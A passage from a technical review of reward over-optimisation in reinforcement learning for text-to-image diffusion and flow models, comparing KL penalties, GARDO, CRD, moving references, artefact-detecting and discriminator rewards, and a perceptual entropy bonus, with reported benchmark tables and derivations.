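| 0.5, 1, 1.5 (stronger for high scores) | 56% | 43% | 1.8% | 0.46 | 0.41 |

Relaxing the penalty on high scores produces the highest proxy reward but a true value of only 0.04, compared with 0.28 for the untrained model. Tightening it suppresses the artefact but also loses some of the real improvement from A to B. If people rated C as highly as the reward model does, the ranking of these two options would reverse. Neither ADRPO nor CRD solves this exact problem, but the choice between them also depends on how far to trust a high score.

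CRD's training rule is a group version of PRDP's regression. For each prompt, it subtracts the group's average from the rewards, does the same for the log-probability ratios, and adjusts the generator until the two sets of differences match. The unknown normalising constant is the same for every image in the group, so the subtraction cancels it. The method estimates the ratios by adding fresh noise to finished images and comparing how well two models predict the original, so there is no need to record every denoising step.

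On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the CRD paper reports a GenEval score of 0.93, an aesthetic score of 5.44 and an ImageReward of 0.98 for CRD, compared with 0.95, 5.25 and 1.03 for Flow-GRPO with its fixed penalty. With the OCR reward, both methods reached 0.92, but Flow-GRPO had the higher ImageReward (0.95 against 0.87). Picture quality was about as good as under a fixed penalty, and the paper's stronger claim is that CRD reaches similar results much faster.

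The adaptive weight sped up training with little visible loss of quality, judging by reward curves and sample images. However, the scaled reward never exceeds one, so the adaptive weight never exceeds the fixed weight it replaces, and a smaller constant β might have given the same speed.

### GARDO's gate

GARDO, from December 2025, scores every training image with two other reward models, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, to find images that the training reward may overrate. It computes the share of the batch that an image beats on the training reward, and subtracts the average share that it beats on the other two. If the training reward is for legible text, an image that beats 90% of the batch on that reward, but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward, gets a disagreement score of 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. Using ranks makes the scores comparable even though the models use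 different units.

The KL penalty then applies only to the 10% of images with the highest disagreement. That share grows by a tenth when a batch's average disagreement is higher than every value from the last 20 rounds, and shrinks by a tenth when the average is lower than all of them. In practice the share stayed near 10%. The penalised images keep their usual advantages, so the penalty opposes the reward on them but does not reverse it.

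The gate can only catch errors in the training reward that the other two models don't share. With a text or counting reward, an unattractive picture with perfect lettering will still rank low on aesthetics. Errors are harder to catch when the training reward is itself a model of human preferences, because it favours similar images and has similar flaws to the other two.

He and colleagues make three further changes:

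- They replace the reference model with a copy of the current generator whenever the KL divergence exceeds 0.0001, or after 100 updates at the latest. Immediately after a reset, the penalty is zero for every image.
- They multiply each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured between embeddings from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network. Two identical winners therefore earn no reinforcement. Below-average images keep their ordinary advantages, so a strange but bad picture gains nothing by being strange.
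- They stop dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which keeps tiny differences in reward from producing full-sized updates.

As written, the diversity factor shrinks the advantages of varied images, although He and colleagues describe it as amplifying them. Two of the original model's images for the same prompt are about 0.22 apart on average, and nearest neighbours are closer still, so a typical good image keeps less than a quarter of its advantage while a bad one keeps all of it. Some of the factor's effect could come from this general weakening of reinforcement.

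### GARDO's results

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after training on each of two rewards. All the training runs compute advantages without dividing by the standard deviation. HPSv3 is the third version of the Human Preference Score. Diversity is the average DINOv3 distance between images generated from the same prompt, multiplied by 100.

| Reward | Method | Updates | Score on that reward | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
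|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | – | OCR 0.58, GenEval 0.63 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| OCR | β = 0 | 600 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| OCR | β = 0.01 | 600 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| OCR | GARDO without diversity factor | 600 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| OCR | GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GenEval | β = 0 | 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GenEval | β = 0.01 | 2,000 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
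| GenEval | GARDO without diversity factor | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GenEval | GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

With the OCR reward, GARDO learned as fast as the unpenalised run and kept HPSv3 and diversity close to the original model's. With the GenEval reward, it also matched the unpenalised run's score, but HPSv3 fell to 9.27, compared with 9.70 for the original model, so GARDO reduced over-optimisation but didn't prevent it. The gate and the resets account for most of the recovery in HPSv3, and the diversity factor adds 0.5 to 0.7 points.

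He and colleagues present ImageReward, the aesthetic score, HPSv3 and the diversity measure as unseen during training. But the gate uses ImageReward and the aesthetic score, so GARDO penalises images partly because they score low on these two. The diversity measure uses the same DINOv3 embeddings as the diversity factor, so its rise to 24.95 is unsurprising. HPSv3 and PickScore are better evidence, and both moved in the same direction. With GenEval, PickScore was 22.40 before training, 22.06 after training without a penalty and 22.34 after training with GARDO.

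The fixed penalty looks slow in this table partly because it is stronger on average. The fixed run by He and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 on every image, while a weight of 0.04 on a tenth of the images averages 0.004. Liu and colleagues also chose 0.004 for both tasks when they applied the penalty to every image. A fixed run at 0.004 would show whether choosing the right images matters or whether a weaker penalty on all of them works as well. ADRPO largely avoids this problem because advantages average zero, which keeps its average weight near β₀ unless clipping affects one side more than the other.

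A second, fairer comparison uses DiffusionNFT, a training method that, like CRD, adds fresh noise to finished images instead of reinforcing denoising steps. With a fixed β of 0.04, it reached 0.72 on GenEval after 400 updates and 0.90 after 1,200, when HPSv3 was 10.04. With GARDO, it reached 0.95 after 400 updates, when HPSv3 was 12.17. GARDO's pictures were better even though its reward was also higher, so slower progress on the reward can't explain the difference. Diversity still fell in every run, from 21.84 before training to 13.70 with the fixed penalty and 14.57 with GARDO.

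### Counting to eleven

Testing whether a fixed reference model blocks new abilities requires a task the original generator can't do. He et al. trained a generator on prompts for one to nine objects, then tested it on prompts for 10 and 11.

| Method | Accuracy on training task | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
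| β = 0 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

A weight of 0.04 badly hindered the generator. At 0.01, however, the penalised model drew 10 and 11 objects, numbers not used in training, about as reliably as the unpenalised one, even though it had learned the training task less well. This weakens the complaint. GARDO's clearest gain is on 10 objects. Since the run with β = 0 had no penalty to relax, GARDO's gain over it must come from another part of the method, perhaps the diversity factor.

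### What limits drift when the reference moves?

When the reference model is reset at each stage, the penalty no longer keeps the generator close to the original model. The CRD paper shows that, for an ideal learner, the stages then add up just as unpenalised updates do, so K stages at weight β end at the best policy for a single penalty of weight β/K. In the A/B/C example, four stages at β = 1 lead to the over-optimised policy for β = 0.25. Updating the reference gradually, as a running average of the generator's weights, slows this process but does not stop it.

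The same problem occurred in real training with CRD. When the moving reference followed the generator quickly, the OCR reward rose faster, but divergence from the original model became large and unstable. The generator ended up drawing plain text on flat backgrounds.

In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained with Diffusion-DPO and replaced the reference model with the current model every 16, 32 or 64 steps. Without further limits, image quality collapsed, and more frequent updates made the collapse worse.

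This happens because Diffusion-DPO scores a picture by how much better the trained model predicts added noise than the reference model does. The trained model can widen the gap between the scores of a preferred and a rejected picture by getting worse at predicting the noise in both, as long as it gets worse faster on the rejected one. Each new reference model starts with the errors built up so far, and training adds more.

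As a remedy, Kang and colleagues track how far the reference model diverges from the original and freeze the reference once the divergence passes a threshold. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Method | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, fixed reference | 21.36 | 0.32 |
| Same, β cut from 5,000 to 1,000 | 21.26 | 0.23 |
| Moving reference, sent back to the original at the threshold | 21.50 | 0.38 |
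| Moving reference, frozen at the threshold | 21.93 | 0.65 |

The last row also includes extra training on the early denoising steps, but the frozen reference alone reached 21.88 and 0.58. In the ideal case, moving the reference only lowers β, yet lowering β directly made both scores worse. This suggests that a moving reference can help in some other way, although Kang and colleagues tried only one smaller β. They judged the images by five automatic scores and did not use human raters or measure variety.

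Another remedy is to keep two references, one moving and one frozen, as CRD and *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (2026) do. *When Anchors Shift the Target* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains why the moving reference can't also do the frozen one's job. In methods that add fresh noise to finished images, a good image gives the model a velocity to aim for, but a bad one gives it only a velocity to avoid, and the push away from that velocity grows as the model moves further from it. A pull towards a recent copy of the generator steadies these updates. DiffusionNFT sets the strength of that pull at β − A, which is ADRPO's rule with a recent copy in place of the original model.

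Cao and colleagues prove that if the strength of the pull is a linear function of the advantage, A, it cannot stabilise training on bad images without also shifting the target for good ones. So they remove the pull for good images and set its strength to −A for bad ones, which makes the push away from bad images constant. A constant push can still move the generator arbitrarily far over a long run, so they add a separate penalty for moving away from the frozen original model.

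They and the CRD researchers both compute that penalty from the original model's predictions with classifier-free guidance. The original model makes much poorer pictures without guidance, so a penalty pulling the fine-tuned model towards those pictures would lower quality.

The mathematics of two references is short. Let α be the weight of the penalty towards the previous policy pₖ, and β the weight of the penalty towards the frozen model p_ref. Each round maximises

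E[r] − α·KL(p‖pₖ) − β·KL(p‖p_ref)

If pₖ is proportional to p_ref·exp(cₖ·r), the next policy has the same form, with

cₖ₊₁ = (α·cₖ + 1) / (α + β)

Without the frozen penalty, c grows by 1/α every round without limit. With any positive β, c settles at 1/β, its value for the best policy under the frozen penalty alone. For α = β = 1, c rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, approaching 1, and the artefact's share never exceeds 4.7%. The moving reference then affects the speed and stability of training but not the final policy. A developer who adds a frozen reference to stop the drift also brings back the restriction that He and colleagues set out to remove.

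GARDO resets its reference at least every 100 updates, so over 2,000 updates the changes from 20 or more stages can add up. Only the gate, the diversity factor and the length of the run limit how far the model drifts. When He and colleagues extended the OCR run from 600 to 1,400 updates, accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51, ImageReward from 0.92 to 0.87 and diversity from 21.60 to 21.03. The decline is slow but in the direction the theory predicts, and a developer using GARDO would still have to decide when to stop training.

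## 2026: what reward models fail to see

A KL penalty limits how far a generator moves from its reference model, but the reward determines the direction. If a reward model gives a picture of a three-legged cyclist the same score as a normal one, the optimal policy under the penalty keeps the odds between the two pictures the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If it scores the three-legged cyclist higher, those odds rise, and a larger β makes the rise smaller. Making such pictures rarer than before training requires a reward that scores them lower.

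### Four rewards and one generator

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, looked for faults of this kind in several rewards. They trained the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps in each of four set-ups and tracked eight automatic measures. The object detector was Grounding DINO, and the prompt-match model was a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture fits its prompt.

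| Training reward | What the measures did | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS and aesthetic score rose; object accuracy and match to the prompt fell | Over-saturated colours, showy backgrounds, poorly placed objects |
| Object detector | Its own score rose; HPS, aesthetic score and DeQA fell | Bare scenes built around the requested objects |
| Prompt-match model | Its own score rose; HPS, aesthetic score and DeQA fell | Bare scenes built around the requested objects |
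| HPS and detector | Smaller, steadier gains | Colours still over-saturated |

The charts for the HPS run stop at step 1,200 because its measures collapsed soon afterwards. PickScore did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. Since PickScore and HPS are both versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices, much of the gain in HPS was probably specific to HPS.

All four set-ups also produced malformed objects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues conclude that training exploits a blind spot common to these rewards, but their measurements support only the weaker claim that training failed to remove the artefacts. Scores from an artefact detector they built did not meaningfully improve during any of the runs. The formula predicts the same result for a reward that is unaffected by artefacts, so the generator need not gain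 anything by drawing them.

### A test on 202 pairs

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures to test the reward models directly. The pictures in each pair shared a prompt, but people had found artefacts in only one of them. A reward model earned one point for scoring the artefact-free picture higher and half a point for a tie.

| Reward model | Clean picture higher | Tie | Damaged picture higher | Accuracy |
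|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Prompt-match model | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, random choices would usually give an accuracy between 43% and 57%. HPS and DeQA fall inside that range. The aesthetic score and MANIQA fall below it, so they tended to score the damaged picture higher. The detector and the prompt-match model usually gave both pictures the same score. When their scores differed, the undamaged picture scored higher about three times in four.

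These results weaken some of the earlier evidence on KL penalties. DeQA scores were one of the main signs that Flow-GRPO's penalty preserved image quality, but a DeQA score near the original model's is weak evidence that objects are well formed. ImageReward, which also favoured the penalised models, is better evidence. The aesthetic scorer is one of the two models that GARDO uses to decide which images to penalise.

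However, the test does not isolate the artefacts, because two pictures for the same prompt also differ in colour and composition. The human labels record which picture had artefacts, not which one people liked better, so a good model of overall preference could reasonably score some of the damaged pictures higher.

### Building a reward for artefacts

ArtifactReward, the detector in the last row, needed about 200 labelled pictures and no training of network weights. It puts a question to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an existing vision-language model: does this picture contain unrealistic artefacts? The score is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

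R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

The procedure changes only the wording of the question. It starts from a simple version, tries each candidate question on the labelled pictures and collects the mistakes. A language model then comments on a sample of those mistakes and rewrites the question. The next round keeps the candidates that give the correct answers the highest probability. One optimised question lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

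The 80% figure is an estimate for new pictures only if the 202 pairs were separate from the pictures used to tune the question. Otherwise it is probably too high.

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each training set-up. The table gives realism scores from WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates the pictures. T2I-R1 is the version of Janus-Pro trained on four combined rewards: HPS, the object detector, the prompt-match model and a model that answers questions about the picture.

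| Training reward | Realism, 1B model | With ArtifactReward | Realism, 7B model | With ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Object detector | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Prompt-match model | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and detector | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| T2I-R1's four rewards | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Realism rose in every case. With HPS, the smaller model's aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. With the detector, which had not led to exaggerated colours, the aesthetic score rose from 0.44 to 0.51.

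Over-optimisation is clearer in the larger model. Training it on HPS or the detector alone made its pictures less realistic, whereas every reward made the smaller model's pictures more realistic. On a second benchmark, which used two fine-tuned models as judges, the gains from ArtifactReward were much smaller. Both benchmarks rely on automatic judges, and GPT-4o may miss some of the same flaws as Qwen.

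ArtifactReward is a fixed proxy that gets about a fifth of the pairs wrong, so a long enough training run could over-optimise it too. The instruction to ignore artistic styles may be a weakness, because a malformed object might pass in a surreal picture.

### When a second reward helps

In the table, the choice of added reward matters more than the number of rewards. Adding the detector to HPS raised the smaller model's realism by 0.03, while adding ArtifactReward instead raised it by 0.12. T2I-R1's four rewards raised realism less than the combination of HPS and ArtifactReward.

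The invented example with plain pictures (A), better pictures (B) and an overrated artefact (C) shows why. The original reward scores them 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the developer averages it with a second reward:

- If the second reward gives B and C the same score, 1, then C's average lead over B shrinks from 1 to 0.5. At β = 0.25, its share of the output falls from 64% to 20%. But C still overtakes B once β drops below about 0.15, instead of 0.30.
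- If the second reward gives C a score of −1, then B has the higher average. C's share at β = 0.25 is 0.4%, and C never overtakes B at any β.

A second reward that ignores the fault therefore only delays over-optimisation, while one that marks the fault down strongly enough can prevent it.

Liang and colleagues report that adding HPS to GenEval delayed the shortcuts. The images kept the requested objects and regained the backgrounds that training on GenEval alone had removed, but with enough training the shortcuts still came to dominate. Their evidence is again mostly sample pictures, and they reached a similar conclusion about the KL penalty.

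Joint training also slowed progress on each reward. With CLIP score, HPS and GenEval weighted equally, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.92 on GenEval after 300 iterations, compared with 0.98 when GenEval was the only reward. HPS reached 0.313, compared with 0.364 when trained alone. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, GenEval reached 0.50 with joint training and 0.64 alone. Some of this slowdown may come from dividing the prompts equally among three datasets, one for each reward. Because of the slowdown, joint and single-reward training should be compared at equal reward, as should training with and without a KL penalty.

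He et al. found a similar drawback when they trained on a mixture of 80% OCR reward, 10% aesthetic score and 10% ImageReward, with no KL penalty. The model learned to write legible text much more slowly than with GARDO, which trains on the OCR reward alone. The comparison covers only learning speed, not picture quality. The percentages are also a poor guide to each reward's influence, because the three scores have different units.

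Adding scores together creates another problem if one is easier to raise. *Trust Your Critic* (2026) describes an image editor trained on two scores, one for carrying out the requested edit and one for leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. Training mostly raised the second, which an editor can do by changing very little. The fix was to keep the total low whenever the edit scored low. In the same paper, an image generator learned to draw black shadows of the requested objects, which earned a high instruction score. The fix there was to give image quality more weight once the instruction score was high.

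### Why a fixed reward becomes unreliable

The developer chooses all these rewards before training, but the generator's images change during training and can become unlike those the reward model learned from.

Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, measured this drift in a video generator trained with a reward model that scores partly denoised clips. They kept the reward model fixed and also trained the generator on real videos to limit the drift. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while a measure of motion in the videos fell from 68 to 28 and image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2. The reward model scored generated clips slightly above real ones from the start, and the gap doubled during training. In another run with a fixed reward model, generated and real clips became almost completely separate in the model's internal features. The generated clips lay beyond the high-scoring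 end of the real ones, where the reward model had no training examples.

Without the real videos, the reward reached about 0.95 within 20 updates, and the picture had collapsed by update 100. Su and colleagues attribute part of this speed to the short path from the reward back to the generator, so reward models that work on finished still images may fail more slowly.

### A reward that keeps learning

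One response is to retrain the reward model on the generator's latest pictures. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, did this with PickScore while training Stable Diffusion 3. Whenever the generated pictures scored higher on average than reference pictures from a stronger generator, they took this as a sign of over-optimisation and retrained the last two layers of PickScore's image network to score the reference pictures higher.

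The new method reached a final PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as Flow-GRPO's 22.82, but human judges preferred its pictures for quality 70% of the time. Because the scores were nearly equal, slower training cannot explain the difference. Some of PickScore's bias remained, as the pictures were more attractive than the original model's but had lower technical quality. Mao and colleagues also report that their method beat a KL penalty, but the penalised run reached a PickScore of only 21.84, barely above the original model's 21.70, so the penalty was probably too strong for a fair test.

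Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FAIL*, go further and replace the preference model with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the generator's pictures from a set of expert pictures. If p(x) is the generator's probability of making picture x and p_E(x) is the expert's, the best possible discriminator gives x this probability of being an expert picture:

D(x) = p_E(x) / (p_E(x) + p(x))

The corresponding log-odds are log( p_E(x)/p(x) ). As the generator makes x more often, p(x) grows and the score falls. A frozen discriminator has no such correction and keeps giving x the same score however often it appears. Averaged over the generator's output, the updated log-odds are

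Σ p(x)·log( p_E(x)/p(x) ) = −KL(p‖p_E)

In the ideal case, an updated discriminator therefore acts as a KL penalty towards the expert instead of the original model, and like any such penalty it includes an entropy term. FAIL uses slightly different functions of D, but they also decrease as p(x) grows. A real discriminator only approximates D, and it can correct the generator only as fast as it learns.

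Ma and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on 13,000 pictures made by a Gemini model, one per prompt. For comparison, they trained a reward model with the same architecture on these pictures and the generator's own, then froze it. UniGen-Bench and DPG-Bench measure how well pictures follow their prompts.

| Method | Steps | UniGen-Bench | DPG-Bench | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on the expert pictures | – | 58.22 | 80.34 | 9.28 |
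| Frozen reward model | 50 | 59.76 | 81.65 | 10.18 |
| Frozen reward model | 400 | 57.97 | 80.35 | 8.90 |
| Online DPO | 400 | 62.83 | 84.25 | 10.73 |
| FAIL | 400 | 62.17 | 84.14 | 10.82 |
| FAIL | 800 | 63.38 | 84.55 | 11.17 |

With the frozen model, every measure got worse between steps 50 and 400, even though the training reward rose. FAIL was still improving at step 800. Online DPO has no discriminator and treats each expert picture as better than the generator's latest output, yet it did about as well as FAIL at step 400. Comparisons with the latest output may therefore matter more than the discriminator.

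Ma and colleagues also combined FAIL with a frozen HPSv3 as a second reward. Following the gradient of HPSv3 alone gave scores of 12.21 on HPSv3 and 58.50 on UniGen-Bench, and some pictures had over-saturated colours and unnatural fine detail. Adding FAIL raised the scores to 12.94 and 60.88 and made the pictures look more natural. The researchers say that HPSv3 alone degraded prompt following, but the UniGen-Bench score was slightly higher than with supervised training, so the pictures are better evidence of over-optimisation. When they used policy gradients instead, adding FAIL raised UniGen-Bench from 61.27 to 64.27 but lowered HPSv3 from 12.56 to 11.75.

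### What updating costs

Updating the discriminator took less than one second of a 53-second training step. Obtaining the expert pictures takes more effort, because the method needs thousands that are better than the generator's own. Ma and colleagues warn that the generator also copies the expert's biases.

FAIL also needs supervised training on the expert pictures first. Without it, the UniGen-Bench score after 800 steps was 55.23 instead of 63.38. The policy gradient version could collapse within about 100 steps without this training, and it still collapsed after about 450 steps with it, despite a KL penalty. Excluding pictures with unusually high KL from each batch let it run for 800 steps.

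Updating the reward can fail completely if nothing ties it to real quality. When Su and colleagues updated the reward without the other safeguards in their method, CoRe, the movement score rose from 68 to 90 by step 300, then fell to 19 by step 750. The videos had become nearly static, which raised their scores for consistency between frames. A discriminator trained only to separate real from generated clips can rely on irrelevant traces of the generator, so CoRe also trains its reward model on pairs of better and worse real videos. It stops training the generator to raise a clip's score once the clip scores as high as a matching real video, and it trains the generator to bring the clip's features closer to those of the real video. The full method avoided the collapse, but its image quality score is 64.4 in the paper's main results and at most 61.5 in the list of individual runs.

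An updated reward does not guarantee variety either. *FAIL* says that combining its method with HPSv3 improves diversity, but none of the scores in that comparison measures diversity. The discriminator is also given only one expert picture per prompt, so it has no direct example of how much pictures for the same prompt should differ.

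## 2026: why policy entropy misses the loss of variety in flow models

A reward that penalises malformed objects can improve the pictures without keeping them varied, because any reward used alone favours the single picture that scores highest. Developers of language models often respond to a loss of variety by adding a bonus for policy entropy, the randomness in choosing each token. Tan and colleagues show that the same bonus has no effect in a flow model. They found that the entropy of the denoising steps stayed flat during Flow-GRPO training while the pictures became more alike, both in their pixels and in the reward model's internal features.

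### An entropy that training cannot change

A denoising step produces the next noisy image as

x_next = μ_θ + σ·√Δt·ε

Here μ_θ is the mean that the network computes, σ is the noise level that the developer has set, and Δt is the length of the step. The noise ε consists of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, one for each number in the latent. The log-probability of the result is

log p(x_next) = −‖x_next − μ_θ‖² / (2σ²Δt) − (d/2)·log(2πσ²Δt)

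Since x_next − μ_θ is just σ·√Δt·ε, the first term equals −‖ε‖²/2, and the mean has dropped out. The average of ‖ε‖² is d. The entropy, which is the average of −log p, is therefore

H = (d/2)·(1 + log 2πσ²Δt)

None of these quantities depends on the network's weights, so an entropy bonus on such a step adds only a constant to the objective. The gradient of that constant is zero, however large the bonus's coefficient. The proof does not apply to token generators or to a flow model that also learned σ, but the usual samplers fix σ in advance.

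The entropy of the whole denoising path does not show the loss of variety either, because it is the sum of the entropy of the starting noise and the entropies of all the steps, each of which is constant.

### How the pictures can still become alike

Training can remove variety just by moving the means. Suppose a single number describes a portrait's setting, with −1 for a beach and +1 for a studio. The sampler draws its starting noise from a standard Gaussian, then takes one step that adds noise of standard deviation 0.1. Before training, the step's mean is −1 if the starting noise is negative and +1 if it is positive. The reward model gives studios slightly higher scores, and after training the mean is +1 for every starting noise.

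| Entropy of | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The denoising step | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| The starting noise | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| The whole path | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| The finished portraits | −0.19 | −0.88 |
| The starting noise, once the portrait is known | 0.73 | 1.42 |

The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative. Half the portraits showed a beach before training and none do afterwards, so the entropy of the finished portraits falls by log 2, or 0.69. The last row rises by the same amount, because a beach used to indicate that the starting noise was negative, and now every portrait shows a studio whatever the noise. Path entropy is the sum of the last two rows, so it stays the same despite the loss of variety.

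### The entropy term in SEE-DPO

The proof also applies to SEE-DPO's entropy bonus, although this is an inference that neither paper makes. In their derivation for Diffusion-DPO, Shekhar and colleagues put the bonus on the entropy of the whole path, which is constant, like the entropy of each step. The weight γ therefore affects training only by changing the loss.

The loss suggests another explanation for the improved stability. For a single step, it treats β·[(1 + γ)·log p − log p_ref] as the reward for landing at a given point. In ordinary DPO, where γ is zero, this implied reward has no maximum and keeps growing in the direction in which training has moved the mean. With a positive γ, it peaks at

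μ + (μ − μ_ref)/γ

where μ and μ_ref are the means of the trained and reference models. For γ = 3, the peak is a third further from the reference mean than the trained mean is. The added term may therefore discourage extreme steps, which would be useful but has nothing to do with making the steps more random.

### Entropy in the features of a picture

Tan and colleagues replace the entropy of a step with a measure of how much the step's noise changes the visible content of the picture. They use a perceptual encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of features. In their example, slightly changing the size of someone's eyes alters the latent but hardly changes these features.

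For each step, they take the noisy latent x that the sampler produced and the mean m around which it sampled. They decode both into pixels and pass both through the encoder. Writing φ for the two operations together, they score the step with a Gaussian centred on the features of the mean:

−log p_perc = ‖φ(x) − φ(m)‖² / (2σ²Δt) + constant

Perceptual entropy is the average of this quantity over steps and images. It is high when the sampler's noise changes the features a lot relative to the amount of noise.

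Despite its name, this measure is only a proxy for the entropy of the generator's images. A true probability density in feature space would need a Jacobian correction for how the encoder stretches and compresses distances, which Tan and colleagues deliberately omit. They show that the measure approximately tracks the variance of the features after one step, assuming that the encoder maps the average noisy latent to roughly the average features.

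For small steps, that variance depends on how sensitive the encoder is to noise at the current image. The measure does not compare finished pictures with each other. In the portrait example, perceptual entropy would be the same before and after the collapse if the encoder were equally sensitive near −1 and +1. In a real generator, pictures that respond strongly to noise during generation may well end up more varied, but only experiments can show whether they do.

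### Why the bonus goes into the reward

Perc-EC (perceptual entropy constraint) adds λ times an image's perceptual entropy, averaged over the denoising steps, to the image's reward. GRPO then compares these combined rewards within a group as usual. When Tan and colleagues instead added regularisation to the loss as a separate term, its gradient conflicted with the reward's and made training unstable.

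The definition of the perceptual score gives a more basic reason to include it in the reward. The score uses images and means from the policy before the update, so it doesn't depend on the weights being trained and would have no gradient as a separate loss term. It can still affect training through the reward, by making some denoising steps more probable than others.

Perc-EC's bonus depends on which noise the sampler drew, so it also avoids the problem with EG-GRPO's bonus for uncertain tokens, which depends only on the position and therefore nearly cancels out on average. The ordinary entropy of a Gaussian step would not work as a substitute. For a single image, it equals ‖ε‖²/2 plus a constant, where ε is the noise. Since ε and −ε are equally likely and have the same length, their effects on the mean cancel.

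Perc-VC (perceptual VAE constraint) subtracts a second term. Its reward is

R − λ·average( log p_perc − log p_latent )

where R is the original reward and p_latent is the ordinary probability of the step. Tan and colleagues present the subtracted quantity as a KL divergence that ties the features to the latent space, where variety appears to survive. It is not a true KL divergence, because the two densities describe lists of different lengths. Since log p_latent is −‖ε‖²/2 plus a constant, Perc-VC amounts to Perc-EC with a correction for how much noise the sampler happened to draw. Apart from GRPO's rescaling, that correction has no average effect on the policy. It could still steady training, because large noise also tends to produce large changes in the features.

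### Results on FLUX

Tan and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on about 37,500 prompts, with PickScore as the reward. To measure variety, they generated 100 images for each of 85 other prompts and averaged the DINO feature distances between images of the same prompt. DINO gives a reasonably independent check because the methods below that use perceptual entropy compute it with PickScore's encoder. PickScore values here are on a scale 100 times smaller than in earlier results.

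| Method | PickScore | DINO diversity | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.226 | 0.70 | 1.09 | 5.84 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 0.54 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| With KL penalty | 0.233 | 0.61 | 1.29 | 6.00 |
| With ordinary entropy bonus | 0.240 | 0.53 | 1.36 | 5.97 |
| With perceptual entropy as an ordinary bonus | 0.239 | 0.69 | 1.37 | 6.08 |
| Perc-EC, λ = 0.05 | 0.240 | 0.66 | 1.45 | 6.41 |
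| Perc-EC, λ = 0.10 | 0.235 | 0.78 | 1.34 | 6.24 |
| Perc-VC, λ = 0.03 | 0.246 | 0.61 | 1.49 | 6.39 |
| Perc-VC, λ = 0.10 | 0.240 | 0.73 | 1.34 | 6.21 |

As the proof implies, the ordinary bonus did not preserve variety. Perc-EC at λ = 0.05 recovered three quarters of the variety lost under Flow-GRPO and lowered PickScore slightly. At λ = 0.10, it made the images more varied than the original model's. The Vendi score, computed on DINO features, showed the same pattern. It was 5.1 for the original model, 2.8 after Flow-GRPO, 3.6 with the KL penalty and 6.4 with Perc-EC at λ = 0.10.

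A straight line between the original model and the finished Flow-GRPO model roughly estimates what stopping early might achieve. At the penalised model's PickScore of 0.233, the line gives a diversity of 0.63, slightly above the penalised model's 0.61. At 0.240, it gives 0.57, well below Perc-EC's 0.66. The real checkpoints may not lie on this line, but on these numbers Perc-EC does more than slow training, whereas the KL penalty may only slow it.

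This is weak evidence against KL penalties in general, because Tan and colleagues tried only one KL weight, 0.001, but tuned λ over three values. Liu and colleagues had used 0.001 for PickScore on a different generator, and Jena and colleagues found that a KL weight that works for one generator can fail on another.

Tan and colleagues also adapted KL-Cov, a method from language models that penalises movement from the previous policy on actions with both high probability and high advantage, because reinforcing those actions lowers a token generator's entropy. Applied to the top quarter of denoising steps, it kept Flow-GRPO's PickScore of 0.243 and raised DINO diversity from 0.54 to 0.59. Selecting the steps by perceptual probability instead gave the same diversity, which complicates the case for measuring entropy in feature space. The ordinary version can't have worked by preserving step entropy,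 because step entropy doesn't change during training. Restraining some of the updates may be enough to keep a little more variety.

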